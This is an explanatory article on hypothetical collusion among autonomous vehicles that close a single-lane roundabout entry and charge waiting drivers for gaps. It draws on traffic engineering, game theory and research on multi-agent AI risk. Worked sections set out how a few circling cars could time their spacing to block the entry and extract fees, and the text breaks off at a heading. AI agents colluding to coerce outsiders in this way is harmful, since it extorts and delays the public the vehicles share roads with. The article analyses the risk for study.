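# Cartel formation among autonomous vehicles at roundabouts

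## The roundabout scenario and the terms it needs

Cartel formation among autonomous vehicles at roundabouts is a hypothetical form of collusion in which several self-driving cars, each serving its own passenger or owner, start working together to control who can enter a roundabout and charge drivers for entry. The idea draws on traffic engineering, game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and the economics of collusion, which originally dealt with firms and now also covers pricing software. Nobody appears to have reported such a cartel on a real road.

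In this hypothetical example with assumed numbers, three automated cars, each with a different owner, have dropped off their passengers near a busy single-lane roundabout. Each car's software learns from experience which behaviour earns its owner the most. The cars keep circling, spaced so that the gaps passing the southern entry are slightly too short for an ordinary driver to use. Forty vehicles queue on the southern road. The driver at the front receives an offer on her phone to have the next car drop back and leave room for 50 cents. She has already waited two minutes, so she pays. The driver behind her receives the same offer. None of the owners planned this, and no engineer programmed the cars to charge for entry.

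The scenario depends on the ring having one lane, so that nobody on it can pass a slow car. Traffic also has to be heavy, because the three cars would have nothing to sell if road space were plentiful. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) describes crossing a roundabout as a merge, a lane change and an exit in sequence. It notes that road space is not scarce in normal traffic, and that vehicles accommodate one another because they all have an interest in not crashing. The manoeuvre becomes competition for a limited resource only in very intense traffic.

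The three cars must also have different owners. If one company owned them all, the fee would be that company's price, and there would be little to explain about how the members came together or why they stay.

### Priority and messages at the yield line

At a modern roundabout, a driver entering gives way to the vehicles already circulating. There is no traffic light, so the driver waits at the yield line for a long enough gap. The yield rule keeps the ring from locking up, because circulating traffic does not have to stop for entering cars. It also gives every car on the ring priority at each entry it passes, and it does not limit how many laps a car may make.

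Researchers often model this moment as a game between cars that decide separately. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout* (2019) covers any number of automated cars at a single-lane roundabout and assumes that they do not communicate. A survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a model in which one automated car approaching the yield line adjusts to whether the driver of one human-driven car on the ring is cautious or aggressive. Neither model includes payments.

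Connected vehicles exchange messages with other vehicles or with road equipment, which gives them more information. The radio link is related to Wi-Fi, and a 2017 article in The Conversation put its range at up to several hundred metres. Loke (2017), in *Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, reviews what the messages contain. A European standard defines a routine message that gives a vehicle's position, speed and direction at a given moment, with a precision of tens of centimetres. An American message dictionary adds collision warnings, emergency-vehicle alerts and vehicle status. Three cars on a ring could therefore hold an exact spacing even where a building or a planted island blocks the view between them, provided the data are reliable. Loke warns that sensor errors, tampering or jamming may make them unreliable.

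These messages concern movement and hazards. Some research proposals add payments, including a scheme in Loke's review that lets vehicles bid in an auction when they need the same piece of road, such as at a roundabout. It is also an open question whether standards should specify how a car responds to a message as well as the message's format. While they specify only the format, two cars can receive identical data and treat a waiting driver quite differently.

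### Cartel, rent, collusion and equilibrium

A coalition is a group of vehicles that choose their actions jointly for their own benefit, and an outsider is any other road user, whether a human or a computer is driving. A cartel is a coalition of independently owned or independently acting agents that extracts payment from others by restricting something they need. The three cars become a cartel when they keep the southern entry shut and open it for 50 cents.

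Rent is income from controlling access to something, beyond what is needed to cover the cost of providing it. Suppose a car on its way somewhere loses 10 cents' worth of time by letting a driver in, and charges 50 cents. The rent is 40 cents. If the car circles only to be in the way, the whole 50 cents is rent, because the driver would have had access without the car and so providing it costs nothing. This is true even if the owner spends most of the money on electricity for the extra laps.

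Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, the agents coordinate their restraint through messages or an agreement. For example, the three cars exchange data to fix the spacing and the price. In tacit collusion, the cars only react to one another. If one car lets a driver in free, the other two do the same for the next ten minutes and none of them earns anything, so each car's software settles on keeping the gap closed to drivers who don't pay. The distinction matters legally because competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements, as *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes in discussing pricing software.

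The two can be hard to tell apart among cars. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expect the distinction to break down for agents whose communication looks unlike ours. A car that slows by two kilometres an hour may be adjusting its distance or signalling to the car behind, and an observer at the kerb sees the same thing either way.

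A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own action. For example, when everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left only puts herself in danger. Roundabout entry has two equilibria. Either the circulating car keeps going and the entering car waits, or the circulating car brakes and the entering car goes. In both cases, each car's action is the best response to the other's. The priority rule determines which equilibrium drivers expect.

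The same concept shows why a cartel does not form automatically. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a standard set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents would both gain from restraint but each is tempted to break it. In an illustrative version with assumed numbers, the agents are two cars on the ring, and each either holds out for the full fee to open a gap or undercuts the other by opening one for less.

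| | Car B holds out | Car B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Car A holds out | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| Car A undercuts | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

A earns more by undercutting whether B holds out (4 instead of 3) or undercuts (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to undercut and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both held out. A cartel should therefore collapse if the cars meet only once, and its prospects depend on whether the same cars meet again.

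### What "emergent" means here

Joint behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interaction of separate agents and no designer asked for it. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the usual example of a flock of starlings, which moves as if it were one body although no single bird contains the pattern. The economist Harrington examines an equivalent case in markets, where managers of rival firms independently adopt learning software and the programs end up charging prices above the competitive level.

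A review of that literature, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), traces the mechanism to a feedback loop. Each program adapts to the conditions it observes, including the behaviour of the other programs, and the others adapt in turn. The loop can also arise without self-learning software if people periodically adjust their programs in response to results. For example, an engineer at one carmaker might notice that a less generous yielding setting shortens trips, release it, and see the other makers' settings drift the same way over the following year.

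Three cars with different owners may still run the same driving program. Brad Templeton (2020), in *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code*, expects no more than a handful of automated driving systems in any one area. Cars with the same software may act in step because they share a program, without communicating or reacting to one another. Hammond and colleagues note more generally that correlated decisions can come from a common cause as well as from communication. So three cars holding back in unison at a roundabout is weak evidence that they have learned to collude.

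Writers also disagree about intention. Chiodo and Müller reserve "collision" for harmful interactions that nobody foresaw, such as two makers' cars meeting head-on because one's strategy is to veer left and the other's is to veer right. They describe collusion as algorithms intentionally working together to break rules. Hammond and colleagues doubt that intent is a useful notion for simple systems, and add that AI systems can collude without their developers intending it, because collusion may turn out to be profitable. Their usage fits the roundabout better, because the driver at the yield line pays 50 cents whether or not anything in the three cars can be said to intend it.

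### Helping everyone, helping members, charging outsiders

Most coordination between automated cars is harmless or beneficial. Vehicles in a platoon travel as a unit at the same speed and spacing, which cuts their fuel use and their risk of an accident. Drivers who take turns at a merge all get through sooner. Students at the University of Cambridge ran a fleet of small model cars on a track and made one stop in the inner lane. TechCentral reported that a queue formed behind it when the cars did not communicate. When they did, the stopped car signalled and cars in the outer lane slowed slightly, so the others could pass with hardly any loss of speed. *A Universal Cooperative Decision-Making Framework for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) simulates a roundabout where a circulating car moves to the inner lane to clear the merging zone for an entering car. The cartel would use the same knowledge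 of positions and control of spacing to close the gap that an entering car needs.

Coordination can also benefit the members and harm everyone else without any payment. The article in The Conversation described a hypothetical coalition of cars that sends false messages about one area of a large car park, so that other vehicles avoid it and leave spaces free for the coalition. It also described two cars that take turns on one spot, making it hard for any other vehicle to park there. The article called the idea seemingly far-fetched, though not inconceivable. A milder version has since appeared in simulation, where a few automated vehicles choose routes jointly, arrive earlier and lengthen other people's trips. In all of these cases, the outsiders' loss is a by-product of the members' pursuit of a parking space or a quicker journey.

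Charging is different because the income comes from the outsiders' loss. A driver who would get through anyway has no reason to pay. But a payment alone proves little, since a car with somewhere to go might honestly sell its place. From the yield line, that sale looks the same as one by a car that circles in order to be in the way. The difference is how the paying driver would have fared without the seller. A driver who pays a passing car to give way is better off for having met it, while a driver who pays the circling car only recovers what that car took.

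### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict is the same failure between agents whose objectives differ but are not wholly opposed. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market.

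In one example of miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another copy to pull over to the left, as in India. A separate model described traffic scenes to both. The two trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the clash, the result is weak evidence of how often real cars would follow conflicting conventions. But it shows that two agents with the same aim, each competent by its own convention, can together block an emergency vehicle.

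The roundabout cartel falls under two of the headings. It is collusion because the three cars are cooperating in a way that people don't want. It also involves conflict between the cars and the queue, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome, among agents with partly shared interests, that could be improved for someone without making anyone worse off. For example, a driver who would pay 30 cents waits because the price is 50, while the car uses energy on another lap. Both would be better off with a deal at 30. The report lists coercion and extortion under conflict. It also names roads among the common resources that profit-seeking companies might soon hand to AI agents, and warns that without governance, such resources could become accessible only to a few powerful actors.

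The double classification matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Better communication remedies miscoordination, and trust and credible commitments remedy conflict, but all of them would also make a cartel easier to run. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building AI systems that cooperate well, acknowledges that greater skill at cooperation should by definition benefit those who cooperate, but may harm the people they exclude and can undermine competition that serves the public. Its example is tools that help criminals trust one another, such as cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web. The agenda leaves open when a gain in cooperative skill does more good than harm.

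### How close anyone has come to the scenario

After the article in The Conversation, other papers discussed similar ideas. In a review the same year, Loke warned that vehicles can form coalitions that exclude non-members from the benefits of cooperation. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) asked what would happen if one manufacturer's cars colluded to disadvantage other brands.

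Templeton's proposal is friendlier in purpose and closer in mechanism. Developers would agree on rules of courtesy, and if one maker's cars broke them, all the others would stop yielding to that maker's cars until it reformed. He stresses that this would be legal and would need no radio link. He also mentions that cars could offer money for priority, and he wants regulators to prevent one group of cars from using its numbers to gang up on the rest. Withholding courtesy would be an unusually strong sanction on a roundabout, where circulating cars don't have to make room for entering drivers.

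*Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) contains the nearest experiment, a simulation of a market where connected vehicles buy and sell the right to go first at a junction. To test for abuse, the simulation included a car that stopped on its approach and collected payments for letting the opposing traffic through. The cars behind could pass it in a second lane. The stopped car's value of time (the money a traveller would give up to save an hour of travel) ranged from 1 to 40 dollars an hour, and traffic ranged from 100 to 900 vehicles per hour in each lane. The car lost money in every case, and it lost more as traffic or its value of time rose. This is evidence against a lone car extorting fees at a junction. It is weaker evidence about a roundabout, where a coalition could share the work and keep moving while others wait, and an empty car's time may be worth very little.

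No published experiment or recorded incident appears to involve a coalition of cars charging a fee at a roundabout. The scenario is worth taking seriously only if four conditions all hold. First, a few cars must be able to control entry, which depends on the gaps they leave and on how long a gap drivers need. Second, they must be able to collect the fee and keep out drivers who refuse to pay. Third, cars that nobody told to cooperate must have a way to start acting together, through learning, shared software or messages. Fourth, the arrangement must survive members who undercut the fee or leave, and drivers who take another road.

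## How a few cars can control entry to a roundabout

Drivers at the yield line wait for a gap they consider long enough to enter. Traffic engineers call this gap acceptance and describe it with two numbers. Codjoe, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Louisiana’s Roundabout Capacity*, define the critical gap as the shortest interval in the circulating traffic that an approaching driver will accept as safe. The follow-up time is the interval between two cars from the same queue that enter through the same gap.

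If the critical gap is 5 seconds and the follow-up time is 2.6 seconds, a 4-second gap lets no cars enter, a 6-second gap lets in one and an 8-second gap lets in two. Cars in the roundabout can therefore control an entry if they can choose whether to leave 4-second or 6-second gaps as they pass it.

### The capacity formula

The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic a road can carry, has a formula for a single-lane entry to a single-lane roundabout:

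c = 1380 · exp(−0.00102 · v)

Here v is the circulating flow, and c is the capacity of the entry, the number of cars that can enter per hour when there is always a queue. The US National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Roundabout Intersection Analysis Methodology* lists this formula as Equation 22-1. The National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) gives the same formula from the manual's seventh edition. With an empty ring, the capacity is 1,380 cars an hour, or one every 2.61 seconds. It drops to 1,016 at a circulating flow of 300 and to 551 at 900.

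The exponential comes from assuming that circulating cars arrive at random. In that case, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t seconds is exp(−v·t/3600). A model by Siegloch, published in German in 1973, treats the number of cars that enter through a gap as growing steadily with the gap's length. If tc is the critical gap and tf the follow-up time, the growth starts at a gap of tc − tf/2. Averaging over random gaps gives

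c = (3600/tf) · exp(−v · (tc − tf/2)/3600)

This matches the manual's formula if tf is 2.61 seconds and tc is 4.98 seconds.

Codjoe and colleagues, however, report a national average critical gap of 4.70 seconds. The difference comes from how engineers fitted the formula. The Federal Highway Administration's *Accelerating Roundabout Implementation in the United States* (2015) took the 1,380 from measured follow-up times, then chose the 0.00102 that best fitted the observed entry flows. The measured critical gap would have given 0.00094. The 4.98 seconds is therefore the critical gap implied by the fitted formula, and the average driver accepts a slightly shorter one.

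The formula also fits the data loosely, with a typical error of about 190 cars an hour over 819 minutes at 24 entries. Drivers differ by region too. Local studies put the critical gap at 4.8 to 5.5 seconds in Wisconsin, 4.1 in Bend, Oregon, and 3.4 to 3.8 in Carmel, Indiana, a city with an unusually large number of roundabouts. Cars spaced just closely enough to keep drivers waiting in Wisconsin would therefore leave gaps that drivers in Carmel would accept.

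These figures describe mostly human drivers. Jiang, Schroeder and Ma (2022), in *Developing Highway Capacity Manual Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Traffic*, worked on corrections for automated traffic at roundabouts. Tumminello, Macioszek and colleagues applied the manual's corrections in a simulation of cars with cooperative cruise control. Both studies examine how automation affects a roundabout's efficiency rather than how it could help a coalition.

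### The same traffic at three spacings

The formula's only input for traffic on the ring is the number of cars per hour. It assumes the cars arrive at random, so it doesn't account for how they are spaced. The following illustration uses assumed numbers. In every row, 900 cars an hour pass the entry, the critical gap is 4.98 seconds and the follow-up time is 2.61 seconds.

| How the 900 cars are spaced | Gaps at the entry | Entries per hour |
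|---|---|---|
| At random | About 29% are longer than 4.98 s | About 551 |
| Evenly | All last 4 s | 0 |
| In bunches of ten, 2 s apart | One 22 s gap after each bunch | About 630 |

With even spacing, a car passes every 4 seconds and no gap is long enough. The bunched case takes a few more steps. Ten cars at an average of 4 seconds each take up 40 seconds. The nine short gaps inside the bunch use 18 of them, which leaves 22 seconds before the next bunch. The first waiting car needs 4.98 seconds and each one after it needs another 2.61, so seven cars get in. Ninety bunches pass in an hour, which makes 630 entries. (Counting whole cars in the random case as well would give about 540 instead of 551.)

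Depending on their spacing, the same 900 cars can therefore shut the entry completely or let in more drivers than random traffic would. Engineers have long known this. *Evaluation of factors influencing roundabout performance*, a study of roundabouts in Georgia, sorts capacity models by their assumptions about the intervals between circulating cars.

On a single-lane roundabout, a car that drives slowly collects other cars behind it and opens a long gap in front, which helps waiting cars enter. To keep them out, a cartel has to spread the traffic evenly.

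### Three cars on a 90-metre ring

A coalition can send the same few cars around the ring repeatedly instead of spacing out 900 separate cars. Suppose the path around the ring is 90 metres long and the cars drive at 7 metres per second, or about 25 kilometres an hour. A lap then takes 12.9 seconds. With three evenly spaced cars, one passes each entry every 4.3 seconds, which is shorter than the critical gap of 4.98 seconds. Two cars would leave gaps of 6.4 seconds, long enough for one driver to enter each time.

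Each circling car passes every entry 280 times an hour, so three cars produce a circulating flow of 840 an hour at all four entries. An ordinary car contributes far less, because at a four-way roundabout a driver going straight across passes one other entry and a driver turning left passes two. The manual's formula would predict about 586 entries an hour at a flow of 840, but the three cars leave no usable gaps.

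The closure also clears the ring of other traffic, because drivers already on it leave within a lap and nobody replaces them. After that, the coalition only has to manage its own spacing.

The number of cars needed is the lap time divided by the critical gap, rounded up. At the same speed, a 150-metre ring would need five cars. If drivers accept gaps of 3.5 seconds, the coalition on the 90-metre ring would need a fourth car. Driving slower also takes more cars, because each lap lasts longer. At 5 metres per second, three cars on the 90-metre ring would pass the entry 6 seconds apart, which would leave waiting drivers enough time to enter.

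A coalition can cause long delays without blocking the entry completely. In another example with assumed numbers, 600 cars an hour circulate and 500 an hour arrive at the south entry. The formula gives a capacity of 748 cars an hour, and the manual's delay equation, as NCHRP sets it out, gives an average delay of 17 seconds over a quarter of an hour. Two cars then start circling the 90-metre ring, adding 560 passages an hour. If the other roads keep supplying 600 cars an hour and arrivals still look random, capacity falls to about 423, which is below demand. The queue keeps growing, and the average delay rises to about 134 seconds.

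### Opening a gap for one driver

A cartel needs to let in a driver who pays and keep out one who doesn't. On the 90-metre ring with four evenly spaced entries, the entries are 22.5 metres apart, or 3.2 seconds at normal speed. Suppose traffic runs anticlockwise, as in the United States, and the driver at the head of the southern queue accepts an offer. The next circling car passes the western entry 4.3 seconds behind the car in front, then slows to an average of 5.1 metres per second. It takes 4.4 seconds to reach the southern entry, which widens the gap there to 5.5 seconds.

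The gap is long enough for only one car. It would have to be about 7.6 seconds for a second to enter, so the next driver in line can't follow the first in for free. The next circling car is now only about 3.1 seconds behind the one that slowed, so no one can enter between them either. If the car had slowed before the western entry, a driver there could have taken the gap without paying.

To do this, the car has to locate the paying driver at the front of the queue, because on a single-lane approach she can't use a gap if anyone is ahead of her. A driver fifth in line would in effect have to pay for the four in front. The other circling cars must also receive notice of the change early enough to adjust. The routine position messages Loke described are precise enough for that, but the driver also needs a signal telling her which gap is hers. The margin is about half a second, so if she hesitates,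 she misses the gap and the coalition has to decide whether to give her another.

When she leaves the ring, the space ahead of her and the space behind her become a single gap again. *Optimal Safe Sequencing and Motion Control for Mixed Traffic Roundabouts* (Chen and Cassandras, 2025) requires an automated car to keep a distance equal to 1.8 seconds of travel plus an allowance for the length of the vehicles. Assuming an allowance of 5 metres, that is 17.6 metres at this speed. Keeping that distance both ahead of her and behind her takes about 35 metres, or 5.0 seconds. This is slightly longer than the critical gap, so a driver waiting where she exits could enter for free unless the circling car behind closes up quickly.

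A driver at the yield line may miss a chance to enter because it isn't always clear whether a car is exiting or staying on the ring. The Federal Highway Administration found that its single-lane model fitted best when it counted a third of exiting cars as circulating, but called the evidence inconclusive because the improvement was small.

### How researchers model entry and sequencing

Chen and Cassandras model much of this manoeuvre for a helpful purpose. In their design, automated cars report their position, speed, control inputs and intended exit to a roadside coordinator. Sensors in the road track human-driven cars, which report nothing. At each merging point, the coordinator lists the orders in which the nearby vehicles could pass, discards the unsafe ones and picks the one that minimises a weighted sum of travel time, energy use and discomfort from cornering. Each owner chooses the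 weights for their own car.

In one example, an automated car with a human-driven car behind it meets a second automated car coming from the other road. The first automated car can slow down and let the second go ahead, or the second can wait until both of the other cars have passed. The coordinator does not put the second automated car between the other two, because the human driver might speed up. In simulations, the method did better than simple yielding, and traffic flowed more efficiently as the share of automated cars rose.

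Turning this system into a cartel would take little technical change. The coordinator already decides who goes first, and it would only need to include payments in what it optimises. But the safety rule would limit a cartel, because it forbids an automated car to merge ahead of a human-driven car that is close to the merging point. Taken literally, the rule would make a circling automated car give way to any human driver waiting at the yield line, so a coalition that followed it could only keep out other automated cars.

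*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout* describes a method that uses no coordinator. Each car has an aggressiveness score, the weight it places on speed over safety, and estimates the scores of its neighbours. Every estimate starts at 0.5 and changes when a neighbour's movements differ enough from what the car predicted. The car then solves a game over the next few time steps, in which more aggressive cars choose their acceleration first. The game includes at most two cars ahead and one behind, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of players.

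Two features of the model would help a coalition. A car that never slows for others would come to look aggressive to its neighbours, which would plan around it. Each car also predicts that another will stay on the ring indefinitely unless it sees signs of that car steering towards an exit, so endless circling would not stand out. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* compares roundabouts to Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. A circling car that visibly holds its speed commits in this way, and the waiting driver's best response is to stay put.

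Neither the coordinator model nor the aggressiveness model includes an incentive for a car to keep circling, though. In both, a car's objective is to get through quickly and safely, and it then leaves. The studies show that software can plan the movements a cartel would need, but they are no evidence that it would select them.

### Where control breaks down

Real drivers are the biggest difficulty. The Federal Highway Administration found no case in its data of entry flow falling to zero. It adds, from anecdotal observation, that when traffic is very heavy, entering and circulating drivers tend to take turns instead of following strict priority. According to a 2005 draft chapter for the manual, published by the National Academies, circulating drivers may adjust their spacing to let others in, or entering drivers may force them to yield. Coalition cars could refuse to make room, but they would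 still have to brake for a driver who pulled out in front of them, and drivers might do that deliberately to avoid a fee.

Studies in California and Wisconsin found that waiting drivers also tend to accept shorter gaps as traffic builds up. A spacing of 4.3 seconds is less than 0.7 seconds below the formula's critical gap, which is only a typical value, so some drivers in any queue will accept a shorter one. The Wisconsin study also found that motorcyclists accept shorter gaps than car drivers do. The zero in the worked example is best read as the result of perfect spacing and identical, patient drivers.

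Entry is much harder to control at roundabouts with more lanes. At a circulating flow of 900 cars an hour, the manual's formulas for a two-lane entry meeting two circulating lanes give about 661 cars an hour in the right lane and 590 in the left, together more than twice the single-lane figure. Cars on the ring can also overtake the coalition. Multilane roundabouts are larger too, with diameters of up to 300 feet according to Codjoe and colleagues. A circle that wide is nearly 290 metres around. Even at 10 metres per second, the coalition would need seven cars to keep the gaps in one lane below 4.2 seconds, a critical gap that an earlier national study found for the right lane of multilane entries.

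A pedestrian crossing in front of the entry can make a paying driver miss her gap. If a driver leaving the ring stops for a pedestrian on the exit road, the cars behind may have to stop too, and the coalition loses its spacing. Codjoe and colleagues note that the manual's method does not cover heavy pedestrian or bicycle activity, or entering drivers who force their way in when flows are extremely high.

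The members' own trips may be the tightest limit on their control of an entry. A car taking a passenger straight across spends about six seconds on the 90-metre ring and passes one other entry. For such cars to keep the southern entry shut, one would have to pass at least every 4.98 seconds, which would require more than 720 member cars an hour at almost perfectly even intervals. Three empty cars can keep it shut by circling. Sustained control by a small coalition therefore depends on cars that are free to keep circling, such as robotaxis between rides. Cars on ordinary trips could at most close or open a gap as they passed.

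### Robotaxis at San Francisco's junctions

Automated cars have already blocked junctions, though not to gain an advantage. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many robotaxis run by Waymo stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped at junctions without crossing, while others stopped in the middle and forced other cars to swerve around them.

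Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco and suspended service on the evening of the power outage, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing the cars, and Axios quoted an account of Waymos blocking some emergency vehicles. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the outage created unusual conditions (Friedman, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Service resumed the next afternoon.

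The cars all belonged to one fleet, so their stopping together isn't evidence of coordination, but the incident does show that automated cars can obstruct a junction even when nobody intends it. On a single-lane ring, drivers behind a stopped car would have had no room to swerve around it. The incident is weaker evidence that the cartel's method would work, because that method relies on moving cars keeping exact intervals. A car stopped with its hazard lights on is also easy to notice and tow away, while three cars circling at normal speed would look like ordinary traffic for at least the first few laps.

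## How cars could charge for entry, and what drivers would pay

A coalition that blocks an entry can earn money from it only if drivers have a way to pay for a gap. Researchers have designed payments for right of way at junctions since at least 2007, but their aim was to let drivers show how much of a hurry they are in, which an ordinary junction doesn't allow. The designs differ mainly in who receives the money. In an auction, drivers pay the junction's operator, while in a direct trade they pay the cars that let them go first, which is what a cartel would need.

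### Auctions run by the junction

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, by Carlino, Boyles and Stone, describes an auction for the next turn at a junction. Software in each car, called a wallet, bids on the passenger's behalf, so someone late for a flight can cross before someone on a shopping trip. All the bids in a lane go towards a turn for the car at the front. In the paper's example, the front car in one lane bids 30 cents and a car behind it adds 20, for a total of 50. That lane wins but pays only 40 cents, the highest total offered by another lane. The two bidders split this in proportion to their bids, so the front car pays 24 cents and the car behind pays 16. The car behind moves up one place but has to bid again for its own turn.

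Letting drivers bid on behalf of the car in front would also suit a single-lane roundabout entry, where drivers further back could pool their money to get the first car moving.

A steady stream of richer drivers could keep a poorer one waiting indefinitely, so the junction's software multiplies the bids of cars that have waited a long time, and of cars whose movement would help traffic flow. Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 drivers, with budgets from nothing to $5 a trip, on the street maps of four American cities. In Seattle, the average trip took 4,713 seconds when cars went in order of request and 2,666 with auctions. Most of that gain didn't depend on money, because the average was 2,926 seconds when every driver had an equal vote. In Baton Rouge, auctions shortened trips only when the multipliers were switched on. Without them, trips took longer than under the first-come rule.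 In Seattle, the multipliers made trips longer.

In another design, cars bid for particular patches of road at particular moments, and each winner pays its own bid. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) found that high bidders waited about 30% less than low bidders. Bidding more than ten times the average brought little further benefit, since even a very rich driver has to get near the junction before reserving a slot. In heavy traffic, the auction also raised the average delay, because one high bid could beat several lower ones from cars that could have crossed together.

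Two of their rules would hinder a cartel. A car may raise its bid but not lower it, so it can't reserve a slot early at a high price to deter others and then rebook at a lower one. If a car at the edge of the junction loses, no car further back in its lane can bid ahead of it in the next round, so no car can be outbid forever.

In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) propose that each driver pay the expected cost of the delay she causes other people, including those who have yet to arrive. They prove that a driver then does best by declaring her true value of time. In simulations of auctions that ignored future arrivals, drivers could gain by overstating it. With values of time between $5 and $10 an hour, the highest payments at a four-lane junction in one set-up were only 0.35 to 0.65 of a cent, depending on the lane and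 the version of the rule.

Under that rule, a driver who enters a ring occupied only by three cars with no destination should pay almost nothing, because she delays nobody who is trying to get somewhere. A cartel's fee depends on how much she would lose by waiting, which can be far more than the delay she causes. A car blocking the entry would also earn nothing from any of these auctions, because the operator keeps the money.

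### Payments from car to car

Auctions take money from drivers as a group because the payments go to the operator, whereas in direct trades drivers pay each other. In the simulations in *Pay for Intersection Priority*, an auction left the average driver worse off than a first-come rule when traffic was light, because the time saved was worth less than the payments.

Le Vine and Polak (2016), in *A novel peer-to-peer congestion pricing marketplace enabled by vehicle-automation*, propose a voluntary market in which cars buy and sell positions in a stream of traffic. The same driver might pay at one point in a journey and receive money at another. They argue that the cars must drive themselves while trading, because a person can't negotiate a series of tiny payments and steer at the same time. The car must also be ready to change its manoeuvre at short notice if a deal falls through. Their simple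 simulation produced both desirable and undesirable outcomes, and they leave open which would dominate in practice.

*Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) models a sale closer to the kind a roundabout cartel would make, in which a car that wants to change lanes pays another car to open a gap. In the simulation, both sides could gain, and traffic overall flowed slightly better except when the road was nearly empty or jammed. This is some evidence that paid gaps need not harm other drivers, at least when the sellers would be on the road anyway.

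Carmakers and payment companies have looked at the idea too. Visa's *Developers map the quickest route to the connected car* (2018) describes a coding competition where one team presented an app that let a driver pay another for room to merge onto a highway. A driver who values her time at $20 an hour would benefit from paying the example's price of $5 only if merging sooner saved her more than 15 minutes.

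Ford's patent application *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperation to Marshal Traffic* (MacNeille, Wisniewski and DeCia, 2018), published in March 2018, describes a system in which "consumer" cars pay "merchant" cars to keep to slower lanes or let them merge. The cars pay in digital tokens, each of which buys 10 seconds of preferential access. A driver late for an appointment might spend 60 tokens for 10 minutes. CoinDesk (2018) reported later in March that Ford had received a patent under the same title.

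The application's legal claims cover a different method, which is more relevant to a cartel. Cooperating cars form two rows across all lanes of a road and hold the ordinary cars between them at a constant speed, so that the drivers can't change lanes. This is meant to bring traffic smoothly through a bottleneck such as roadworks. MacNeille and colleagues expect the method to work when as few as 3% of the vehicles take part. The same control module in each car would manage both the rows and the tokens. The application doesn't propose charging the trapped drivers to get out, but it describes both a way for a few cars to control many others and a way for cars to charge for access.

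None of these designs appears to be in use on public roads in 2025 or 2026. The published record consists of simulations, a competition demo and Ford's patent, though a small private trial could go unreported.

### How one direct payment works

*Pay for Intersection Priority* sets out the payments in the most detail. Each car approaching a junction sends a controller its route and its value of time. The controller compares each possible crossing order with the one currently planned. For each order, it multiplies the time each car would save or lose by that car's declared value of time, then adds up the results. It chooses the order with the highest total.

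Cars that cross sooner in the new order pay, and cars that cross later receive money. Call the payers' total gain G and the payees' total loss L, both in money. The change is worthwhile when G is larger than L, and the paper's equations then reduce to a short formula:

total payment = (G + L) / 4

The formula is based on what would happen if the two groups couldn't agree. The controller would then toss a coin to choose between the old order and the new one, so on average the payers would gain G/2 and the payees would lose L/2. If the controller switches to the new order for certain, the payers gain another G/2 and the payees lose another L/2. The rule splits the net gain, (G − L)/2, equally, so each group ends up (G − L)/4 better off than with the coin toss. The payees must therefore receive L/2 + (G − L)/4, which equals (G + L)/4.

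In this example with assumed numbers, car C is due to cross first while cars A and B wait on the other road. If A and B go first instead, each saves 12 seconds and C waits 12 seconds longer.

| Car | Value of time | Worth of the change | Payment | Net result against the old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $24 an hour | Gains 8 cents | Pays 3 cents | 5 cents better off |
| B | $12 an hour | Gains 4 cents | Pays 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents better off |
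| C | $18 an hour | Loses 6 cents | Receives 4.5 cents | 1.5 cents worse off |

Here G is 12 cents and L is 6, so the payment is 18/4, or 4.5 cents. A pays twice as much as B because it gains twice as much. If there were several payees, they would share the money in proportion to their losses.

C ends up worse off than if it had kept its turn. It gains only compared with the coin toss, where it would have lost 3 cents on average. Payees do at least as well as under the original order only when the payers gain three times as much as the payees lose. This would be a poor deal for a car on a roundabout, which already has priority over cars at the yield line, so its owner would want at least the full 6 cents.

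The formula also makes the payment grow with G. Anything that worsens the payers' starting position gives them more to gain from the change, and a quarter of the increase goes to the payees. A car that could lengthen other drivers' waits would therefore have some reason to do so.

### What the simulations found about cheating

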